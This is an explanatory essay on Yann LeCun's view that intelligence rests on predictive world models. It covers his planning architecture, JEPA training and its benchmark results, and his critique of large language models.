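# Yann LeCun's thesis that prediction through world models is the essence of intelligence

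## What does LeCun mean by saying that prediction is the essence of intelligence?

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, holds that a machine becomes intelligent by learning to predict the world, especially the effects of its own actions. In his January 2017 lecture slides, *A Path to AI*, he wrote, "The essence of intelligence is the ability to predict." He went on to say that an agent plans by simulating the world and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company he co-founded to build AI around learned models of the world.

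LeCun often uses the example of a learner driver. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper that sets out his full proposal, LeCun (2022) asks how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards by trial and error, may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly. LeCun argues that the teenager can foresee the skid because they already have a world model, a learned predictor of the next state of the world from its present state and an action. He thinks they built most of this model by watching things move and fall, years before they started driving.

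That is good evidence that prior knowledge makes learning fast, but weaker evidence about where that knowledge comes from or what form it takes. Some of it may be innate. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) themselves point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal starts life with a randomly initialised network.

LeCun claims little of this as new. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Since the 1950s, engineers working on optimal control have used a similar method, simulating a machine under a proposed series of commands and adjusting the commands until the simulated result is good. Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna design brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another early researcher on neural networks, complains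 that the 2022 paper rehashes his own work from the 1990s without credit. LeCun replies that neither of them invented world models. DeSegur recounts the quarrel in *The Eighty-Year Argument* and finds some merit in both positions.

### The architecture of 2022

What LeCun does claim as his own is mainly the assembly. The proposed agent has six modules.

Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. The estimate is a representation, a list of numbers that keeps the information relevant to the task and drops the rest. The world model computes the state that would follow from a given state and a possible action. It also fills in what the sensors missed.

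The cost module reduces any state, real or imagined, to a single number that is high when the agent is badly off. This number, which LeCun also calls energy, is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost. Designers fix the intrinsic cost in advance, and learning cannot alter it. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise when it overheats, runs low on battery or takes a heavy knock, and fall when it satisfies its curiosity or is around people. The critic is a trainable network. It retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost the agent incurred some time later, and learns to predict that cost from the state.

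The actor generates sequences of actions and searches for one with a low cost. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states with their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for each task, partly by changing the weight of each term in the cost. LeCun supposes that the agent has only one world-model engine, which the configurator adapts to each task. The agent can then use knowledge from one task in another, but it can plan only one complex task at a time. He suggests that people may be unable to reason consciously about two problems at once for the same reason.

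Every module is differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor can chain these calculations backwards from the cost to compute the direction in which to adjust each action to improve the predicted outcome.

### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-1 it reacts: a policy, which is a network that maps states to actions, produces a[0] = A(s[0]) from the current state s[0], and neither the world model nor the cost plays any part in the choice. In Mode-2 it plans. LeCun compares the pair to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". A Mode-2 episode runs like this:

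1. Perception encodes the present situation as the state s[0].
2. The actor generates a trial sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the consequences one step at a time, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), with each predicted state serving as the starting point for the next prediction.
4. The cost module computes C(s[t]) for every predicted state, and the sum of these is the cost of the whole sequence.
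5. The actor changes the actions to bring the sum down, and steps 3 and 4 run again until it settles on a cheap sequence.
6. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence, observes the result, and plans afresh.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In the classical version, an engineer writes the world model and the cost function by hand, whereas LeCun's agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

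For example, a robot on a line starts at position 0, and its goal is at position 2. It can move by -1, 0 or 1 at each step, and it looks two steps ahead. Its cost at each step is the squared distance from the goal. Three of the nine possible sequences of moves are enough to show the method.

| Actions | Predicted positions | Cost at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, then 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
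| (1, 0) | 1, then 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, then 1 | 4 + 1 | 5 |

No other sequence has a lower cost than (1, 1), so the robot takes the first step in that sequence and plans again. If the step worked, the robot is now at 1, and the best plan is to move once more and then stay put, at a cost of 0. If its wheels slipped and it is still at 0, the new plan starts from there. The robot discards the rest of the plan each time so that a failed prediction does no further harm.

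If the goal moves to -2, only the cost function changes. The robot's model of how moves change its position is as good as before, and the same search yields (-1, -1) with no new learning. A Mode-1 policy that had learned to reach 2 would set off in the wrong direction. Much of the appeal of LeCun's scheme is that it separates knowing how the world works from knowing what to aim for.

The toy example is also simpler than a real robot's problem. Three moves and ten steps give 59,049 sequences, whereas a real robot has joints that move continuously and a world that is only partly predictable. LeCun prefers to follow the gradient of the cost instead of trying every sequence. He concedes that this can fail where the cost jumps abruptly as the actions change, in which case the actor must use tree search or other older methods. The critic estimates later cost, which lets the agent stop simulating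 sooner. LeCun would also train the Mode-1 policy to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 found, so that with practice the agent can perform a skill without planning it.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan joins three claims, and someone could accept one while rejecting the next.

One claim is that general intelligence needs a predictive model of the world. Plenty of competent behaviour does not need one. Dupoux and colleagues list reflexes and habitual actions among the things animals do without consulting such a model. So the claim has to be about general ability in situations that the agent has never practised and where learning by trial would be slow or dangerous. It also needs a strict definition of a model. Anything that chooses well must contain some information about consequences, and if that counts as a model, the claim is close to a truism. LeCun's architecture requires something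 more specific, a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

LeCun also claims that the agent must use this model to search over actions at the moment it decides. In a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, printed in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he called solving new problems by search "absolutely crucial". Some reinforcement-learning systems, however, use a world model only to practise during training, and afterwards act from a reactive policy without searching. LeCun's own Mode-1 works in much the same way for practised skills, so his claim about search applies to problems the agent has not practised.

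LeCun's third claim is that the agent should learn its model largely from sensory data such as video, and should predict representations of what comes next, leaving out the details that nobody could predict. In the Manyika conversation, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. JEPA, the family of networks he has developed for the purpose, applies this principle. This claim is separable from the first two. An engineer who writes down the equations of a rocket and optimises its thrust has a predictive model and a search over actions, but no learning from video. Two generations of control engineering thus support the first two claims for narrow machines but do not test the third.

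LeCun has kept the thesis that agents plan by prediction but reversed his view of what they should predict. In 2017, he presented the slogan that prediction is the essence of intelligence alongside networks that generated the next frames of a video pixel by pixel, and he described one such technique, generative adversarial networks, as extremely promising. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, lists generative models and video generators among the things that a world model should not be.

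### Essence or means?

In the Brown lecture, LeCun also defines intelligence as the ability to handle an unfamiliar task with little or no training, a definition that does not mention prediction. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper with LeCun among its four authors. They propose measuring intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills. They find the argument for world models persuasive, but call these models "a useful mechanism" and add that their definition of intelligence does not dictate a particular architecture.

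On that definition, prediction is a means to intelligence. A weather model predicts well, but nobody thinks it is intelligent, because it has no goals and takes no actions. And if someone built a system that learned new tasks quickly without any identifiable world model, LeCun would have to call it intelligent by his own standard. The slogan is easier to defend as an empirical hypothesis that combining prediction with search is how systems come to adapt quickly, and perhaps the only practical way.

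The robot on the line shows both the appeal of the bet and its limits. The robot needed no training to pursue a new goal, because it already had a model of the world it was in and somebody could write the goal as a cost function. On ice, where a move of 1 sometimes carries it 3, the robot would have to learn before it could plan. Both cases can be called a "new task", but planning alone handles only the change of goal.

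### Is reward enough?

A rival school puts reward at the centre of intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it cached them and mislead other squirrels about the place. On this view, perception, motor control, memory and social skill all follow from the one goal, provided the environment is rich enough to demand them. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned Go from a signal of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and found openings and shapes that surprised human experts. One of the paper's four authors is Sutton, whose Dyna LeCun counts among the forerunners of his own work.

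"Reward Is Enough" considers prediction as an alternative to reward and rejects it because prediction may help a system make sense of its experience but gives it no principle for choosing what to do. This objection is correct if LeCun's slogan is taken literally. It doesn't apply to his architecture, where the cost, which is reward with the sign reversed, provides that principle.

LeCun argues that a machine can learn far more from prediction than from reward, because prediction provides much more feedback. A reward is one number, and it may come rarely. In 2017 he estimated that pure reinforcement learning gives a machine a few bits of feedback on some of its trials, while predicting the missing parts of its input gives it millions of bits per sample, though unreliable ones. He cited Hinton's argument that a brain has about 10^14 synapses and lives for about 10^9 seconds, so it needs something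 like 10^5 constraints every second to set them all, and only perception supplies that many. In a section headed "Reward is not enough", LeCun concludes that if an agent learns its world model by predicting what it observes, observation determines most of its parameters and reward plays a minor part.

LeCun also contrasts his design with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the environment and the agent can learn what reward an action brings only by trying it. In his design, the cost function is part of the agent, so the agent can apply it to imagined states and compute how to improve on them before acting.

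Silver and colleagues anticipated much of this. They write that a reward-maximising agent may well build predictions of its observations and plan with them, and they don't guarantee how many trials learning will take. So the two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues offer a theory of what abilities are for, while LeCun offers one of how an agent could acquire them without too much trial and error or harm. AlphaZero fits both, since it learned from reward and also looked ahead through possible moves. But it is a poor guide to how practical trial and error is elsewhere, because losing a game of Go does no harm, unlike crashing a car. The practical disagreement is over how much an agent should learn by trial and error. In the Brown lecture, LeCun advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, and to use reinforcement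 learning only when a plan turns out differently than predicted, to correct the world model or the critic.

### What the proposal leaves open

LeCun described the 2022 paper as a working document in the ZDNET interview *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*. He acknowledges in the paper that it has no set procedure for finding the best actions, no mechanism for considering competing interpretations of an ambiguous scene, and only a rough idea of how the short-term memory should work.

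The largest gap in LeCun's design is the configurator, which he calls the "most mysterious" part. Its most important job is to set the subgoals that any ambitious task depends on. A half-hour commute lasts 1.8 million milliseconds, too long for any agent to plan as one string of muscle commands. LeCun's solution, in outline, is a hierarchy of world models. In the Brown lecture, he illustrates it with a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the cost is the distance to Paris, and the plan that minimizes it begins with getting to the airport. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, where the cost is the distance to the airport and the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

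The outline does not explain how a machine would discover that "get to the airport" is a useful unit of planning. In most existing methods, people define such intermediate steps beforehand. LeCun wants the system to learn them, but leaves the question of how the configurator could do so "open for future investigation".

Four years later, Dupoux and colleagues describe a comparable controller, System M, which monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty and determines when the agent should explore, plan or act. They suggest that evolution, or an engineered equivalent, should fix the controller's basic rules so that the agent does not have to learn them during its lifetime. They call System M a blueprint that still needs substantial work. Any such controller also needs a working world model to control, and LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training world models was arguably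 the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

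## How does LeCun propose to learn a world model, and how well does it work?

The obvious way to train a world model is to show a network some video and have it draw the next frame. LeCun was still presenting such networks in 2017. He turned against them because the past rarely determines every detail of the future. Suppose a ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. One pixel will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. A network that predicts either 1 or 0 for that pixel has an expected squared error of 0.5, but predicting 0.5 reduces the error to 0.25. Training therefore favours a picture with a grey ball on each side of the post, even though the real ball can only go one way.

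A network could instead learn how probable every possible frame is. LeCun considers this intractable, since even a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Current video generators partly avoid this problem by learning to draw samples from a distribution without calculating the probability of every possible frame, so each run produces one sharp future rather than a blurred average. His remaining objection is that predicting every pixel is wasteful. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a network that predicts pixels has to place every blade, although an agent usually needs only the path of whatever is moving through the field.

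### Predicting representations, and how that goes wrong

LeCun's alternative is JEPA. An encoder turns the present input x into a representation s_x, and an encoder also turns the future or hidden input y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y without drawing y:

ŝ_y = Pred(s_x, a, z)

Here, a is the agent's action, and z is a latent variable that stands for information missing from x, such as how the ball will bounce. Different values of z give different possible futures. Training reduces the distance between ŝ_y and s_y. The encoder can drop the grass, because keeping details that cannot be predicted does not reduce this distance.

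V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel, the two systems whose planning this section covers, leave z out, so their predictors give a single answer for each history and action. The problem of the ball and the post then returns in another form. Either the encoder drops the direction of the bounce, or the predictor outputs a compromise between two representations. This does no harm when the system is predicting grass, but it could when the system is predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

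The training objective also has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, the predictor can output those numbers too, and the error is zero. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the representations vary but only along a few of the available directions. If the network had to reconstruct its input, constant representations would not give zero error, because they contain no information about which input produced them.

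V-JEPA, Meta's video version, avoids collapse by taking its targets from a copy of the encoder that is updated slowly and not adjusted directly by training. This works in practice, though nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

A more transparent remedy is to add terms to the objective that penalize collapse. Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun did this in *VICReg* (2021), whose three terms *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out in full. The invariance term is the squared distance between the representations of two related inputs. The variance term takes the standard deviation of each number in the representation across a batch of inputs and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − standard deviation), so a constant encoder gets a penalty of about 1 for every number. An encoder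 could still avoid this penalty by copying one varying number into every position. To prevent this, the covariance term adds up the squared covariances between different positions and divides by the number of positions. For a representation of two numbers, this term is 1 if they are identical with variance 1, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced with LeJEPA, constrains the whole shape of the distribution of representations, not only its variances and covariances. It pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing for that shape directly is hard when the cloud has hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that matches along every line matches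 as a whole. The test also penalises collapse, because a collapsed encoder's outputs project to a single point on every line. Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they could prove that it minimises the error of simple predictors later trained on the representation, over a broad range of tasks not specified in advance.

LeWorldModel combines these pieces into what is probably the simplest JEPA world model so far. Its loss has two terms:

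L = ‖ŝ[t+1] − s[t+1]‖² + λ · SIGReg(S), where ŝ[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

S is the set of representations in the batch. The weight λ is the only one that needs tuning, and Maes and colleagues set it to 0.1. The loss for PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns directly from pixels, has seven terms and six weights to tune.

### Does it learn physics?

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA had learned from ordinary videos by predicting the representations of hidden parts, with no training for this test. As each video played, it predicted the representations of the coming frames,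 and the researchers measured how far these predictions were from what followed. They counted V-JEPA as correct when its error was larger on the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys, which is some evidence against the view that a learner needs inborn knowledge of objects. V-JEPA was good at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape, but on GRASP it showed no significant advantage over untrained networks for collisions or solidity, which a robot must account for before it pushes something.

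The comparison with pixel prediction is also weaker than it looks. Garrido and colleagues tested only one pixel predictor, which was trained on different data from the model it was compared with, and they caution that their results do not show that pixel predictors cannot learn physics. In a later test on IntPhys, Nvidia's video generator Cosmos scored 85%. Cosmos predicts in a compressed space, but that space comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, the kind of training LeCun wants to avoid.

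That result comes from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test built because V-JEPA had scored close to the maximum on the old one. It has 1,416 photorealistic videos, with moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. On the main set, V-JEPA 2 came first among the models with 57.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% and Cosmos 49.4%, while people scored 96.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model and a poor guide to what language models can do now. V-JEPA 2's score is still sobering, because it had learned from over a million hours of video, well over ten times the hours a teenager has been awake.

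### From watching to acting

Video shows what happens but not which action caused it, so Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on internet video and images. Then they froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures and had no rewards or task labels. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans by comparing the representation it predicts a series of movements will produce with the representation of a photograph of the goal.

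The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that maps images directly to actions. Octo had already learned from over a million robot trajectories, and the researchers trained it further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure is the average across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

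| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is the best evidence for LeCun's idea that an agent can learn most of its world model by watching and then needs little practice. But people helped the robot. For picking and placing, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

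LeWorldModel, by contrast, has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and learns everything from recordings of the environment in which it will plan. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it compresses each frame into about 200 times fewer pieces. DINO-WM also predicts representations, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit of predicting representations instead of pixels.

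LeWorldModel's results are mixed. *stable-worldmodel*, a May 2026 benchmark by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, reports that it succeeded 94% of the time on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, against 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. On OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube in three dimensions, LeWorldModel scored 72%. DINO-WM, whose encoder had already been trained on about 124 million images, scored 86%, and a network that imitates recorded behaviour without a world model scored 84%. LeWorldModel also lost to both DINO-WM and PLDM on Two-Room, the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. LeWorldModel's creators suspect that such a simple world varies in too few ways to fill the high-dimensional Gaussian that SIGReg requires.

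### What a JEPA recovers, and when it breaks

In another preprint from May 2026, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero give this suspicion some theoretical support. They assume that a few underlying quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, generate everything the camera records. They prove that a perfectly trained LeJEPA recovers those quantities, up to a rotation or reflection, if the quantities are independent, follow a Gaussian distribution and drift in a particular random way. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard lemmas as given.

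The proof uses the fact that LeJEPA training pulls the representations of successive moments together while SIGReg keeps them spread out. If each quantity has a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, a linear function of it keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic one has 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinearity therefore makes the representations of successive moments less alike, so training removes it. Rotating the true quantities leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a planner that measures its distance from the goal will choose the same actions as if it knew the true quantities.

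Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within the broader class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian quantities come with this guarantee. When they sampled the poses of a simulated two-joint arm from a Gaussian, the representation matched the joint angles well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). R² never exceeded 0.5 when the poses came from a controller pursuing goals. A working robot mostly records purposeful behaviour, so Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something closer to random exploration. The theorem also covers only the encoder, and an agent must still learn what its actions do. Even in the ideal case, each number in the representation may mix several quantities, a limitation that *DSReg* (2026) tries to remove by recovering the quantities one at a time.

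The *stable-worldmodel* benchmark shows how fragile the trained systems are by changing one feature of Push-T at a time while keeping the physics of pushing the same. LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time with the original colours, 6% with a new background colour, and 22% with a new block colour. PLDM did about as badly, and DINO-WM fell from 20% to 10% with the new background. An encoder that kept only what matters for pushing would have ignored the colours. Training did little to teach the encoders of LeWorldModel and PLDM to do this, since they learned only from Push-T recordings, which didn't include the new colours. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on a far wider range of images, but its predictor learned from the same recordings.

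Maes and colleagues found that a world model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans would succeed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) followed JEPA world models through training on Push-T. Their predictions kept improving, but their planning stopped improving after the first pass through the data. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, the correlation between prediction and planning performance was −0.010. Training measures a single step from a real state on familiar data, whereas planning feeds the predictor its own outputs through action sequences that may never have appeared in its training data. Both prediction and planning were worst where training data were sparse. Predictions therefore need to be accurate in the places where the planner searches, not just better on average.

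One response is to keep learning after deployment, which LeCun also favours when a plan turns out differently than predicted. *AdaJEPA* (2026) reports gains from light updates at test time when the appearance, layout or dynamics of a task change. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports a larger gain on Push-T with the actions rotated. A frozen JEPA had a success rate of 0.08, AdaJEPA 0.12 and JEPA-TTT 0.49 at its best, so even JEPA-TTT failed about half the time.

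Long plans remain hard because errors accumulate as the predictor uses its own outputs as inputs, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Moving closer to the goal in representation space also doesn't always bring the agent closer to reaching it, for example when the goal is right behind a wall. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) changed the representation so that distance approximates the number of steps to the goal. This raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 54% for the better of two standard JEPAs to 63%, and on the harder of two wall tasks from 55% to 71%.

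Destrade and colleagues did this with a method from reinforcement learning, and their best encoders learned only from that method's training signal. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made the results worse. This is some evidence against the view that prediction should shape the representation almost entirely on its own, although LeCun, one of the paper's five authors, did allow for a learned estimate of future cost in his 2022 design. For distant goals, Destrade and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of representations, and Maes and colleagues name hierarchical models as the next step for LeWorldModel. Neither system chooses its own subgoals, so neither can yet plan the trip from New York to Paris.

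### The case for generating

Eric Xing's research group agrees with LeCun that a model should reason over abstract states, but thinks training should also check those states by generating observations from them and comparing these with real ones, which LeCun's approach does not do. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and *PAN* (2025), which presents the group's own world model, draws on it. The group argues that a model that compares representations only with other representations can collapse, or lose information without penalty. It also argues that a model that reconstructs observations well must predict representations well too, while the reverse does not hold.

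SIGReg addresses the worry about collapse well, but it only partly addresses the worry about lost information, because a representation can be perfectly Gaussian and still omit something that a later task needs. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the general scene survived, but finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, did not always. LeCun could accept the asymmetry between prediction and reconstruction as intended, because a representation that predicts well without supporting reconstruction has left out irrelevant details, such as blades of grass. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can know in advance which details are irrelevant.

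Generative models also have a longer record in control. The Dreamer systems learn a compact state partly by reconstructing images, then practise actions in situations they predict. In a survey of 200 papers, *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning and that an earlier version of Dreamer learned on a real robot. DeepMind's Genie learned a set of actions from unlabelled internet videos and generated playable two-dimensional worlds. Of the 163 systems in the survey, 100 generate video with autoregressive or diffusion methods and only five are JEPAs, although the survey excluded work on pure representation learning.

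Wang and colleagues also criticize the generators, which can produce realistic video without being usable simulators. Objects appear or disappear for no reason, geometry drifts over long runs, and the same action can have different visible effects at different times. Only six of the 163 systems let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation runs.

### Where predicting representations has helped

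Direct comparisons are scarce. Assran and colleagues ran one in their second laboratory, giving Cosmos the same robot recordings and the same planning method as V-JEPA 2-AC. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos, at 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, at 800. Using V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Using Cosmos, it never placed either, though the two models tied at 20% on grasping the box. V-JEPA 2-AC also has a real practical advantage, since a single pick-and-place takes over an hour at four minutes an action. But Cosmos is a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. The test therefore can't show how much of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage comes from predicting representations and how much from being small and well tuned.

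*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of predicting representations instead of the input itself. In a controlled simulation, planners using either method did about equally well on short, easy tasks. Those that predicted representations pulled ahead as the researchers added unpredictable noise to the observations and increased the number of steps to the goal, and the gap was widest at 25 steps. This is what we would expect if LeCun is right, since a good encoder should drop noise, and small errors have longer to build up when a task takes more steps.

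His third claim, that a world model should learn from sensory data and predict representations, therefore has support when scenes contain a lot of irrelevant detail and plans run for more than a few steps. So far that support comes from small simulations and table-top robot arms. Training V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video showed that the training method scales, but the planning built on it still covers only a few seconds of movement towards a photograph that a person supplies.

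## Does the thesis show that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence?

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun calling the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". JEPA's results so far fall far short of justifying that confidence, but his case doesn't depend on JEPA. It rests on four arguments about how language models work and what they learn from, and he has changed some of these arguments as the models have improved.

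Developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model then writes autoregressively, adding each token it produces to the text and using the longer text to produce the next one.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, argued that autoregressive models are "doomed" because their mistakes accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

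P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, the model gets 37% of 100-token answers right, but about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers. LeCun adds on the slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if e is the same for every token, errors are independent and no error can be undone. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The last condition matters most, because a model that writes a wrong line of algebra and then corrects it can still reach the right answer. If it repairs 99% of its errors, the effective e falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 90%. At 100,000 tokens, the same repair rate gives only about a 0.005% chance of success, so longer outputs require the model to repair a larger share of its errors.

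*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models a plan and all the facts they needed, so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. In one respect the models did worse than LeCun's formula implies, because they became more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The formula also implies that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task that a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

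METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to real work. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If errors came at a constant rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would have about one chance in 134 million of finishing a 27-hour task. The tasks have changed since 2025, so this comparison is rough, but developers have clearly cut the effective error rate greatly while keeping autoregressive generation.

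LeCun's formula is still somewhat relevant where people need reliability. If the error rate is constant, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

Errors can also compound in LeCun's own agents. In the Brown lecture, he describes his world model as "applied auto-regressively", and JEPA planners do lose accuracy over long plans. One of his answers is to plan at a higher level of abstraction, where a trip to Paris takes a handful of predictions instead of millions. The other is to replan after every step.

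Both are good answers, but a language model can use them too. A coding agent can work from an outline, run its program, read the error message and revise the code. In both designs, feedback from outside the model stops many errors from compounding, but it comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

### Is text too thin?

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child has seen by age four, after about 16,000 waking hours. His estimates have changed a lot in two years.

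| | 2024 interview | 2026 Brown lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Text for an LLM | 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes | 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes |
| Child's vision | 16,000 hours at 20 megabytes a second ≈ 10^15 bytes | 16,000 hours at 2 megabytes a second ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 bytes |
| Child's lead | 50 times | 1.2 times |

The gap between LeCun's estimates of how much data a child takes in through the eyes and how much a language model trains on has almost disappeared. This is partly because models now train on more text, but mainly because he cut his estimate of what the optic nerves carry by a factor of ten. By November 2026 he put both amounts at about 100 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He still concluded that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

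Neither set of figures supports that conclusion by itself, because bytes measure storage, not knowledge. An infant who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count. Children born blind grow up intelligent without the visual data, although LeCun estimates that touch carries about as much information as sight. V-JEPA 2 did not score far above chance on IntPhys 2 despite training on a million hours of video.

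Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection with LeCun in 2024, suggesting that language is already compressed and so contains more knowledge per byte. LeCun agreed, but replied that compression makes text harder to learn from. A network that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy, and video has far more of it than text. This is a reasonable point about which data are easier to learn from, but it doesn't establish that text lacks the knowledge needed for human-level intelligence, and the byte counts do little to support that claim.

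The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and many current models learn from images and video too. LeCun called such additions "hacks" in 2024. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), by October 2026 he accepted that LLMs capture knowledge from text, images and video well, but said they lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. This later objection is about how the models learn, while the original argument was about how much data they get.

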